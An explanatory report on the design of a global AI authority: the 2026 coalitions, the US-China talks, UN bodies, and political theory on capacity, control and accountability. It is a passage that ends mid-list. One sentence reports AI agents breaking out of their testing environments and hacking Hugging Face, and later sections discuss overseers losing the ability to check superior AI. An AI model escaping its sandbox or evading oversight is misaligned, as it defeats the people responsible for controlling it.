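# How strong a global AI or security authority should be, and who controls it

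## What a global authority is, and who is asking for one

A global authority over artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international body that states have authorized to make decisions about how companies and governments develop and use AI. Similar bodies already exist for nuclear material, telecommunications and seabed mining, though their powers differ widely. No body has comparable powers over AI, and in 2026 heads of government began to argue openly about whether to create one.

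Suppose a company is training a new model, which means running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. An international body concludes that the model will be too dangerous and orders the company to stop. The company's own government disagrees, perhaps because it doubts the evidence or wants the model for its army. Unless the body can overrule that government on what the government regards as its own security, it can only halt training that host governments are willing to halt anyway. A body that can halt a training run anywhere must therefore be able to overrule governments, including powerful ones. This makes the argument hard, because it is unclear who could then overrule the body when it is wrong, or when one member has quietly taken control of it. The same problem arises for a security authority strong enough to stop a state from starting a war.

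### Capacity, control and accountability

An authority's capacity is what it can in fact learn, decide and enforce. Control is the ability of others to direct, block, correct or remove it. In the case above, capacity includes finding the chips, judging the model and enforcing the order, while control includes reversing the order or dismissing the official who signed it. The wording of a treaty guarantees neither. An authority with a legal right to halt training but no means of finding data centres has little capacity. Members with a right to dismiss its director have little control if they learn of the director's decisions a year late.

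Accountability, which is narrower than control, means that the authority must disclose and justify its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes three conditions from the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct (information), a competent body can demand a justification (debate), and that body can impose consequences for poor performance (judgment). Rost finds that the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that contain AI meets all three. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees discuss it, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend meets the conditions less well, starting with information, because vendors can keep their methods a trade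 secret.

Control and accountability can exist without each other. A state that can block every order has a great deal of control over the authority, even if no official has to explain a decision to anyone.

Rost also points to a condition that usually goes unstated: overseers must be able to evaluate independently what they oversee. An AI authority would meet this difficulty twice. Its staff would have to understand models that the companies know far better, and the governments supervising the staff would have to judge whether the staff had got it right. The gap in expertise is already wide, as Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

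States can hand power to an authority by delegation or by pooling, and the choice affects who loses control. Delegation means giving tasks and discretion to an independent secretariat, board or court. Pooling means that states still decide jointly, but the others can outvote any one of them. If an authority has 100 members and 67 votes are enough to halt a training run, up to 33 members can be bound by an order they opposed, while the majority keeps its control. If the members instead let a chief inspector order a halt overnight, all 100 give up some control for at least that night. An authority could use both, for example by letting the inspector's order lapse after a week unless 67 members confirm it.

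Control by member states is also different from control by citizens. Member states can control an authority firmly while their citizens have little control over it. Control is democratic when it traces back to citizens, directly or through governments they can vote out, so control by a member state is democratic only to the extent that the state is. Many states are not democracies. China, one of the two leading AI powers, is a one-party state. The governments that have asked for an international institution include those of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies whose people cannot vote the government out. Even in a democracy, citizens' control is very indirect. Voters choose a parliament or a president, who appoints a minister, who instructs a delegate, who casts one vote among many on a board.

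This matters for claims of legitimacy, which can mean either the right to rule or people's belief that a body has that right. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the word in the first sense in November 2026. According to a UN News Service report carried by allAfrica (2026), he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead reform of global governance because the whole world is represented there. His argument rests on the membership of states and doesn't address how well those states represent their people.

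### A ladder of strength

People who want "an international body for AI" may want very different things. This report sorts the proposals into five levels, from weakest to strongest.

1. Scientific advice. The body gathers evidence and publishes it, and nobody has to act on it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is on this rung.
2. Standards and convening. The body writes common standards and calls states together, but it cannot check or compel compliance. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, writes technical standards for communication networks.
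3. Inspection. The body carries out verification, which means checking by inspection, records or technical means that a state or company keeps to an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Rost classes as treaty-based inspection, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.
4. Licensing and prohibition. Certain activities require the body's permission, and it can refuse. The International Seabed Authority has this power over mining in the deep seabed beyond national waters: under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a contract with it.
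5. A monopoly on advanced AI or on major armed force. No existing body has either. The UN Security Council can authorise states to use force, but it has no army of its own and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

In the case of the disputed training run, a scientific panel could issue a warning, a standards body could call a meeting, and inspectors could establish that the company had crossed an agreed limit. Only an authority with powers of licensing and prohibition could order the run to stop. Member governments have more reason to care about who controls an authority as its powers grow, because they can ignore a bad report with few consequences but would break the agreement by ignoring a bad prohibition.

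### Where governments stand

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September 2026 debate, while five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The centre, a research institute at New York University, describes three efforts under way at the same time: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's own new processes.

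#### The coalitions

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the most prominent coalition on 21 September. Its founding text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), covers the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

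Their wording on an institution is cautious. They call on UN member states to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Standards and convening are on the second rung. Verification is on the third, but the word "enable" is ambiguous. An institution could enable verification by sending its own inspectors into data centres, or merely by publishing test methods for national agencies to use. When a model crosses a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, but nothing in the Call would let it halt the training run. The Call therefore clearly reaches the second rung and, on a generous reading, the third.

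Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Nine more then joined, as The Independent Singapore reported in *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, bringing the total to about 30. Neither the United States nor China is among them.

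Støre and Stubb held an online follow-up on 28 October with leaders from 31 countries, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Experts from interested states are due to discuss possible international mechanisms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a more immediate step, a pilot scheme in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, as they do in aviation. The scheme would fit on the second rung and could start without a new institution.

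About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had asked for somewhat more on 13 October. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes a body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of security incidents. The scientists also want independent oversight and, at first, isolation of frontier models from outside networks. The standards and registry are second-rung tasks, and the oversight would reach the third rung only if the body itself did the checking. But Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, although the President of the European Commission had signed the Call.

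A second coalition formed around the Paris Call of 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries and ten AI companies as its first signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. These promises resemble inspection and even a halt, but the companies made them voluntarily and no international body can enforce them. Macron has argued that countries should make agreement to the declaration's principles a condition of access to their markets. That would allow some enforcement, but the power would lie with the states that have large markets.

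#### The United States and China

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, The Irish Times reported. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said at the meeting that talks between states about AI must not "drift toward global governance". Trump gave his reason after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington that week: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." A country that believes it is ahead expects to lose more than it gains by opening its laboratories to others. It would have the same objection to inspection under almost any voting rule, so designing a better board would not by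 itself resolve that objection.

China did not sign the Call, but it supports a role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that states should align their technical standards and soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework". Common standards are a second-rung aim. If "consensus" means that every state must agree, the proposal involves no pooling, because the other states could not outvote China and no order could apply to a Chinese training run without China's consent. On that reading, China and the United States are closer than their speeches suggest. China wants a global framework and the United States does not, but neither has offered to let an international body overrule it.

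*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

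When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their public positions had hardly changed. Trump again opposed global regulation and Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In late November it was still unclear whether the dialogue had held a session of its own. These arrangements do not reach any rung, because they create no body that could advise, inspect or decide. They may still help a future body of that kind, since exchanging test methods and incident reports would give the two governments some practice in the work of verification.

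#### The UN's own bodies and the Bridgetown summit

The UN already has two bodies on the lower part of the ladder. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Scientific Panel, to assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to bring states together. The first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, Stokel-Walker reports. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined a discussion on AI before. The panel presented its first report around the same time, and in September it described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

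The panel is on the first rung. The Dialogue does the convening half of the second rung but doesn't set standards. Oweke, who helped secure the creation of both, expects the year's events to change little at the UN in the short run, because the first chance to review the two bodies and perhaps strengthen them comes in 2027 or 2028. Member states can introduce a resolution at any time, but he says winning over the US government would be extremely difficult. Nighat Dad, who has served on the panel, told Stokel-Walker that the brakes "sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

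At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres and the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called on states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres wants states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

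The summit produced a political appeal, not an agreement. Berliner Zeitung notes that the closing declaration has no firm funding, that it is still unclear who will join, and that there is no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China. Guterres also said he was seeking compatible national approaches rather than a single model. The framework is therefore a second-rung proposal. Independent evaluation would lift it to the third rung only if the evaluators worked for an international body, and his preference for national approaches suggests that many would not.

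Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had suggested a more formal route in the September debate, a UN framework convention on AI safeguards modelled on the UN's approach to climate change, perhaps with an institution for common technical standards. Conventions of this type usually begin with general duties and leave the demanding ones to later agreements. As he described it, the institution would start on the second rung, though the treaty could give members a legal basis for granting it more authority later.

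None of these governments has asked for an international power to license or prohibit the training of AI models. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. Mottley came closest to asking for such a power. Asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. A government that Barbadians can vote out would control the switch, which would stop a model's use in Barbados but not its training abroad.

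## Whether more capacity means less control

The history of states gives reason to doubt that more capacity always means less control. Some governments have been both powerful and tightly controlled, and others have been neither. Even so, a government that considers letting an international body stop training runs will probably assume that it gives up some control with every power it grants. If that were always true, the safest authority would be the weakest one that could still do the job.

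### A government that controls itself

Madison argued in *Federalist, no. 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, that the design of a government must both enable it to control the people it governs and force it to control itself. He considered dependence on the people the main control on government, but wrote that experience had shown that other safeguards were needed too.

Madison's additional precautions concern how the branches of a government relate to each other. To keep the branches independent, the members of each should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no branch should depend on another for its pay. Officials also need legal means and personal motives to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. These precautions don't require a weak government. Madison thought the legislature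 would naturally dominate in a republic, and he wanted to strengthen the executive so that it could resist. In that case, giving one part of the government more capacity increases control over the whole.

The American design also divided power first between the states and the federal government, then among the branches of each. Madison called this a "double security" because the two levels would control each other and each would also control itself.

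Weingast (1995) writes in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that a state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to seize its citizens' wealth. People have little reason to trust a ruler's promise not to confiscate if nothing stops the ruler from breaking it once they have invested. Markets therefore need political institutions that make the promise credible, and Weingast argues that federalism did this in England and the United States. Where provinces regulate their own economies, they must compete for people and money, and an owner who fears confiscation in one province can move to another.

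According to Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism*, Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman replied in 1997 that, under a range of plausible conditions, federal systems will not behave as Weingast predicted. In those cases, further decentralisation may reduce efficiency.

An AI authority would have particular trouble using Weingast's solution, which relies on companies being able to move from one jurisdiction to another. A ban on dangerous training fails if a company can escape it by shifting its work to another country, so an effective ban has to remove the protection that competition between governments gives to owners. Member states might still be able to leave the treaty, but an authority that any state can leave at will cannot guarantee a halt to dangerous training.

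### Two meanings of a strong state

The sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 essay "The Autonomous Power of the State" distinguishes two meanings of a strong state. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without regularly negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions across a territory, which takes things like roads, records, tax offices and trained officials.

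A state can have much power to act without anyone's consent but little capacity to carry out its decisions, or the reverse. An ancient emperor could have a courtier killed on a whim but needed local notables to collect taxes in a distant province. A modern democratic government can tax almost every worker's wages each month but needs a court's approval to keep one of them in prison. Mann also described states with much of both, such as the Soviet Union, and states with little of either, such as the feudal kingdoms of medieval Europe.

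The same distinction applies to an AI authority. If its director can order a halt alone but depends on host governments to find the chips and switch them off, the director has despotic power on paper, but the authority has little infrastructural power. If the authority instead has inspectors in every large data centre who can act only after the members have voted, it can do far more, even though its staff can do far less without consent. People who fear a strong authority are mostly thinking of a director who can act alone, while people who want one are mostly thinking of the inspectors.

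The two kinds of power are still connected, because equipment and staff can outlast the rules that limited them. A register of chips built under strict voting rules would be just as useful to a later director who ignored those rules.

### How state and society can strengthen each other

Mann's distinction shows that capacity and control can vary separately, but it doesn't explain why some states end up with both. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) offer a mathematical model to explain this in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, using "state capacity" in Mann's infrastructural sense. Their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor* makes the argument for general readers. The corridor is the space in which state and society are balanced and liberty can survive.

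The model has two players, an elite that controls the state and a society of everyone else. Each has a stock of capacity between 0 and 1. The elite's stock, s, includes tax collection, courts and administration. Society's stock, x, is its ability to organise and act together, for example through assemblies, strikes and protests. In each period both sides decide how much to invest in their stocks, which shrink if not maintained. The two sides then contest power, and the winner takes the country's whole income. The elite wins if s is greater than x plus a random amount that represents luck, so its chances depend on the gap between the two stocks.

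The results come mainly from two assumptions. One is that small strokes of luck are more common than large ones, which makes extra capacity most valuable when the sides are evenly matched. Under the distribution of luck that Acemoglu and Robinson use for a simulation, adding 0.01 to a side's capacity raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point when the sides are level, but by only about a tenth of a point when they are 0.8 apart. Both sides face this drop, so when the gap is large, the weaker side gives up and the stronger side stops trying as hard.

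The other assumption is that building capacity costs more at the start. A tax system needs trained, paid and supervised collectors before it can raise much money, and a national protest movement needs organisations before it can fill a square. Below a threshold γ, the model adds a surcharge that grows as capacity falls. Away from the limits of 0 and 1, the elite therefore invests up to the point where

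h(s − x) = c′(i) + max(0, γ − s).

Here h(s − x) is how much a little more capacity raises the chance of winning, c′(i) is the ordinary cost of a little more investment, and the last term is the surcharge. Society follows the same rule with x and s swapped, though its costs and threshold may differ.

From these rules Acemoglu and Robinson derive three stable long-run outcomes. The starting balance determines which one a country reaches.

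| Outcome | Starting balance | Long-run capacities | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive state | Elite and society roughly level | Both reach their maximum | Switzerland |
| Despotic state | Elite well ahead | Society falls to zero; the state stops short of its maximum | Prussia |
| Weak state | Society well ahead | The state falls to zero; society stops short of its maximum | Montenegro |

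In the inclusive case, the elite builds up the state to keep pace with society, and society organises further in response. In the despotic case, the elite has already won and gains little from investing more in the state. The most capable state in the model therefore faces the strongest society, which is the opposite of what a simple trade-off between capacity and control predicts.

The three outcomes depend on impatience. If both sides care enough about the future, the despotic and weak outcomes disappear, and every country ends up inclusive whatever its starting point. Acemoglu and Robinson find impatience plausible because a ruling family may die out or lose its state in a war. The simplest version of the model fixes total income, so the race makes both sides stronger without making anyone richer. They relax this assumption in an extension, reasoning that capable states and well-organised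 societies also produce more.

The three historical cases, Switzerland, Brandenburg and Montenegro, were similar in many ways at the start. Switzerland and Brandenburg, which later merged with Prussia, both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, and Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous herding societies with clans. War then affected the three differently. In 1291 three Swiss cantons with their own assemblies swore to help each other and to accept no outside judges, and threats from the Habsburgs drew more cantons into the alliance.

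In Brandenburg-Prussia, the ruler Frederick William wanted a better army after the Thirty Years War. In 1653 the Estates, the assemblies that approved taxes, granted him money for six years and let him collect it himself. He used this to start building his own bureaucracy, then taxed without the Estates' consent and broke their resistance by force. Montenegro's clans fought the Ottomans continually, but they never accepted a state. They revolted when their prince tried to raise taxes in 1853, and a clan member assassinated him in 1860.

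The evidence that Switzerland ended up with the more capable state is thin. Acemoglu and Robinson put tax revenue in 1860 at 5% of national income in Prussia and about 10% in Switzerland. But the Swiss central government took less than 2%, and they infer the rest from the ratio of local to federal taxes in figures that start in 1965. Tax is also only one measure of capacity. Prussia listed at least a quarter of its male population for military recruitment, and it might well rank higher if the two states were compared by their armies. Acemoglu and Robinson also chose their three cases to illustrate a model, so the cases are a weak test of it.

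The model is still a coherent account of how capacity and control can grow together, provided that society is able to push back. Keeping a state weak doesn't make it accountable. *The Narrow Corridor* uses the term Paper Leviathan for a state, such as Colombia's, that is both incapable and unaccountable. An international authority could turn out the same way, with too few staff to inspect anything and a director whom nobody supervises.

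### Size and the citizen's share

Even when capacity and control grow together, a larger political unit can leave each citizen with less say. The political scientist Robert Dahl described this problem in "A Democratic Dilemma" (1994), while Europeans were arguing over how much power to give the European Union. In a small unit, citizens can take a large part in decisions, but the unit can't deal with many of the problems that matter most to them. A larger unit can, but each citizen has much less influence over how it does so.

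The kill switch that Barbados's prime minister wants illustrates the dilemma. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a voter there would have a noticeable say over the switch. A world authority could also stop AI training abroad, but if everyone alive had an equal say in its decisions, each person's share would be about one in eight billion.

Madison thought size was an advantage because a large society contains so many interests and sects that a majority will rarely unite to oppress a minority. He concluded that larger societies are more capable of governing themselves, as long as they stay within a "practicable sphere". His argument is compatible with Dahl's, because Madison was concerned with a minority's safety from the majority and Dahl with each person's influence on the outcome. A world authority with many members might be hard for any one faction to take over and still leave an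 ordinary citizen with almost no influence. Dahl later doubted that international organisations could be democratic at all.

### What survives at world level

The state-society model applies to the world only if something can act as society. If that means the world's citizens, they start from a very weak position. They can't vote out the authority's leaders or refuse to pay it taxes, because there is no world electorate and no world tax. Acemoglu and Robinson draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that people struggle to act together when they can't communicate, build trust or expect a common future. The world's citizens have had little practice at acting together against a shared authority. In the model, they are below the threshold where organising becomes easier, and an authority that was strong from the start would probably be on the despotic path.

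If member governments take the place of society, the balance is reversed. They have armies, tax revenue and intelligence services, while a new authority has only what they give it. The authority would then probably be weak, and the strongest members would ignore it, much as Montenegro's clans ignored their rulers. This is closer to the present position of the United States and China. A balanced outcome would also not necessarily be democratic, since some of the governments strong enough to check the authority are not democracies.

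Switzerland is the most encouraging precedent, because self-governing cantons built a common authority without giving up their own assemblies. But this took centuries. The cantons' delegates began to meet regularly after 1415, and the cantons did not finish consolidating a modern central state until about 200 years after the Holy Roman Empire recognised Swiss independence in 1648. They also faced an outside enemy, which the world as a whole does not. Fear of an AI disaster might unite governments in the same way, but they disagree about how likely one is.

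Society might organise in response to the authority instead of in advance. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's finding that British protest shifted from local disputes to national campaigns between 1758 and 1833, as the state grew. An authority whose decisions affected people's jobs or security could similarly provoke campaigns across borders. But British campaigners had a national parliament to pressure, and the change took 75 years.

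Some of Madison's precautions would work without a world electorate. An authority's founders could have different bodies appoint its director, board and judges, and prevent any one of them from setting the others' pay. National governments could supply part of the double security by checking the authority from outside, but the quality of those checks would vary. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) confines its own plan for checks and balances over AI to liberal democracies, because such mechanisms presuppose a structure of government that can distribute power, which many potential members lack. If the authority also commanded armed forces, someone would have to be able to control them.

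Dependence on the people is much harder to replace. Madison considered one alternative, a power independent of society that could protect minorities from the majority, but thought it unreliable because it might side with an unjust majority or turn against both sides. A board of experts appointed for long terms and outside voters' control would be close to what he described. Members may still want one, because experts are likely to judge a training run better than diplomats would. But they would need another way to remove experts who abused their position.

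### Delegation and pooling in existing organisations

Existing organisations can help answer the narrower question of whether states that delegate power to independent staff or courts also pool it by accepting majority votes. Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues compiled the main dataset for *Measuring International Authority* (2017), covering 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They read treaties and rules of procedure to find out who decides matters such as admitting members, setting the budget, making policy and settling disputes. They then gave each organisation one score for delegation and another for pooling.

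Delegation and pooling don't reliably rise together. The European Union scores high on both, but many organisations rely much more on one than the other. Hooghe and Marks treat them as separate dimensions because they solve different problems. States delegate authority when they need someone to gather information and keep the work moving, and they pool it when they want to stop a single member from blocking everyone else.

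The East African Community has a court that residents can bring cases to, yet its heads of state decide by consensus. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which has only a small secretariat, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for every party if consensus fails. The founders of an AI authority could follow the Protocol by having members vote on whether to halt a training run and limiting the staff to gathering evidence.

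The dataset can't settle whether capacity and control trade off, because it records formal rules. Its scores don't establish how much an organisation gets done or how closely members watch its staff. But the dataset is some evidence against the idea that national control and a powerful authority are opposite ends of a single scale.

### How AI could upset the balance

All of these arguments are about societies in which people do the work of governing. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider what happens when machines can do that work. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a society out of the corridor on either side. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

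AI could push a government towards despotism most directly by making monitoring easier. A government with millions of cameras has never had enough people to watch the footage, but an AI model could analyse it all continuously. Enforcement could then become nearly perfect, which is a problem because many laws rely on officials overlooking minor breaches. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police officers often let drivers do this, but once the habit was visible in software, US regulators had Tesla recall the software in 2022. An AI authority could similarly check the records of every large training run instead of a sample, and it would then have to decide how to treat thousands of small violations that inspectors would once have missed.

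AI could also replace officials who can refuse to carry out orders. A government that wants to act unlawfully currently needs many officials to cooperate. Bullock and colleagues note that human officials bring motives and loyalties to their work that AI agents may not reproduce. They also warn that controllable AGI would naturally leave decisions to very few people without deliberate arrangements for decentralised input. An international authority run largely by AI agents would have the same weakness, and fewer staff who might warn its members about an abuse.

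Society's own capacity could shrink at the same time. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AI replaces most workers, striking would give them much less leverage. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores the related possibility that human-level AI concentrates the global economy so radically that democratic institutions break. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very large consequences.

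A society can also leave the corridor if its state becomes too weak to govern. If powerful AI spreads to individuals and private groups faster than governments adopt it, those individuals and groups could use it to hide money, invent identities or coordinate insurgencies. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than officials could follow, even if nobody was trying to hide anything. Governments would use AI to see more while others used it to conceal more. Bullock and colleagues describe possibilities rather than make forecasts, and they don't estimate which side would win.

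They also give a reason to expect slower change than the technology would allow. In one field trial, a fraud-detection model identified fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. An AI authority that could detect every forbidden training run would have the same problem if its members had not agreed how to respond.

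To keep societies in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend that humans keep meaningful oversight of AI decisions and that governments use privacy-enhancing technologies, which can reveal a specific fact without exposing the data behind it. An inspector might use one to confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without seeing the model. The researchers also want AI to help large numbers of citizens take part in decisions. These aims are sensible, but most are still proposals, and some depend on the AI systems they are meant to restrain.

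Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability between an authority and its overseers grows. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an extreme, hypothetical case in which a superintelligent AI system has limited authority to govern. Today a court, a legislature and an auditor can each catch what the others miss. In Rost's case, such checks weaken together because they all depend on people being able to understand what the system is doing.

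An authority run by humans would be a milder version of this if it had much better AI than its members. Madison's separate branches would then give less protection, because the board, the court and the national governments could all be relying on the same analysis from the authority's staff. Members could reduce the danger by paying for their own evaluators, with access to models as good as the authority's.

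## The dangers of too weak and too strong an authority

Members who pay for their own evaluators protect themselves against an authority that misuses its power. An authority with too little power is also dangerous, because a catastrophe it fails to prevent could do more harm than its own abuses would. Philosophers and economists have long discussed both dangers, mostly in debates about world government. An AI authority would be much narrower than a world government, but it would need some of the same powers.

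### The case for a strong authority

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

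His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep this secret for long, and they could not rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later, people would start destroying cities.

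The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

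His argument for stronger institutions has three premises:

1. Some future technology will let a few actors cause a catastrophe.
2. Deterrence will not stop all of them.
3. Preventing the rest takes reliable policing within states and reliable coordination between them.

The first premise rests mainly on a trend. Huemer (2020) observes that almost every advance makes technology more potent and more efficient while leaving it open to misuse. If that continues long enough, he argues, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, perhaps with a device for genetic engineering. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. Trends can stop, and defences improve too. Bostrom can reply that he treats the hypothesis as an open question and claims only that nobody should be confident it is false. That is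 fair, but it shows only that a black ball is possible, and how much power to give an authority depends on how likely one is.

Deterrence fails against people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Governments could try to reduce that number, for example by screening biology laboratory workers. But Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If 1,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 1,000, with each doubling equally likely, then stopping 500 of them would prevent devastation only if it took more than 500. The range contains about ten doublings, so the chance of that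 is about one in ten.

Deterrence has a better record with states. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Bostrom acknowledges that some scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk of nuclear war has always been very low. He argues that deterrence worked partly because each superpower happened to have submarines that the other could not reliably find, so each could strike back after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of being attacked first could have started a war. Bostrom sees a similar problem in a race to build superintelligent AI. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a competitor who will take greater risks.

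Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what reliable policing could involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officials review anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. Countries would need to coordinate because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom would treat that country as a delinquent member of the international community even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy.

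Governments might reasonably prefer not to build anything like this until they see a specific danger, since they acted together to protect the ozone layer once they understood the threat to it. Bostrom replies that they might have only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He adds that seeing a danger may not be enough. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. His point about warning time is stronger. It supports preparing in advance but doesn't establish how much preparation is enough.

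Coordination also can't protect states from a mistake they all make. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because one form of lithium, which they had assumed would not contribute, added to the explosion. Bostrom accepts that some technologies could cause devastation by accident even if everyone involved cooperated. A powerful AI authority could approve a training run that every expert wrongly considered safe.

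Bostrom calls his argument one reason in favour of building such institutions. He leaves others to weigh the arguments against them, and does not conclude that the world should build them.

### The case against a strong authority

*Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of a single world government, grants that such a government would reduce most of the largest risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. The exception is the risk of a stable tyranny capable of mass surveillance, which the essay counts as an existential risk.

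Kant worried about too strong a global authority long before modern surveillance. In *Perpetual Peace*, an essay from the 1790s, he preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a single power that absorbed them all. He believed that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of good and finally collapse into anarchy. He still wanted to change relations between states, so he proposed a federation of independent republics. He hoped that balance and lively competition would keep the peace, rather than a despotism "on the graveyard of freedom".

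Kant's claim about size looks weaker now. Governments in his time sent orders by horse and ship, and India's government now governs more people than lived in the whole world when he wrote. But India and other very large democracies share power with states or provinces, so they are closer to a federation than to the monarchy he feared. Modern communications would also let a despot send orders just as quickly.

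Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, is more pessimistic than Kant about what would follow. Kant expected a world despotism to fall apart. Bryan Caplan, an economist, fears that it could last for a thousand years or more. His argument, with some points that other writers have added, comes to this:

1. A strong world body could fall into the hands of tyrants.
2. They would face no outside rival that could defeat them or show their subjects a better way to live.
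3. Dissenters would have nowhere to go.
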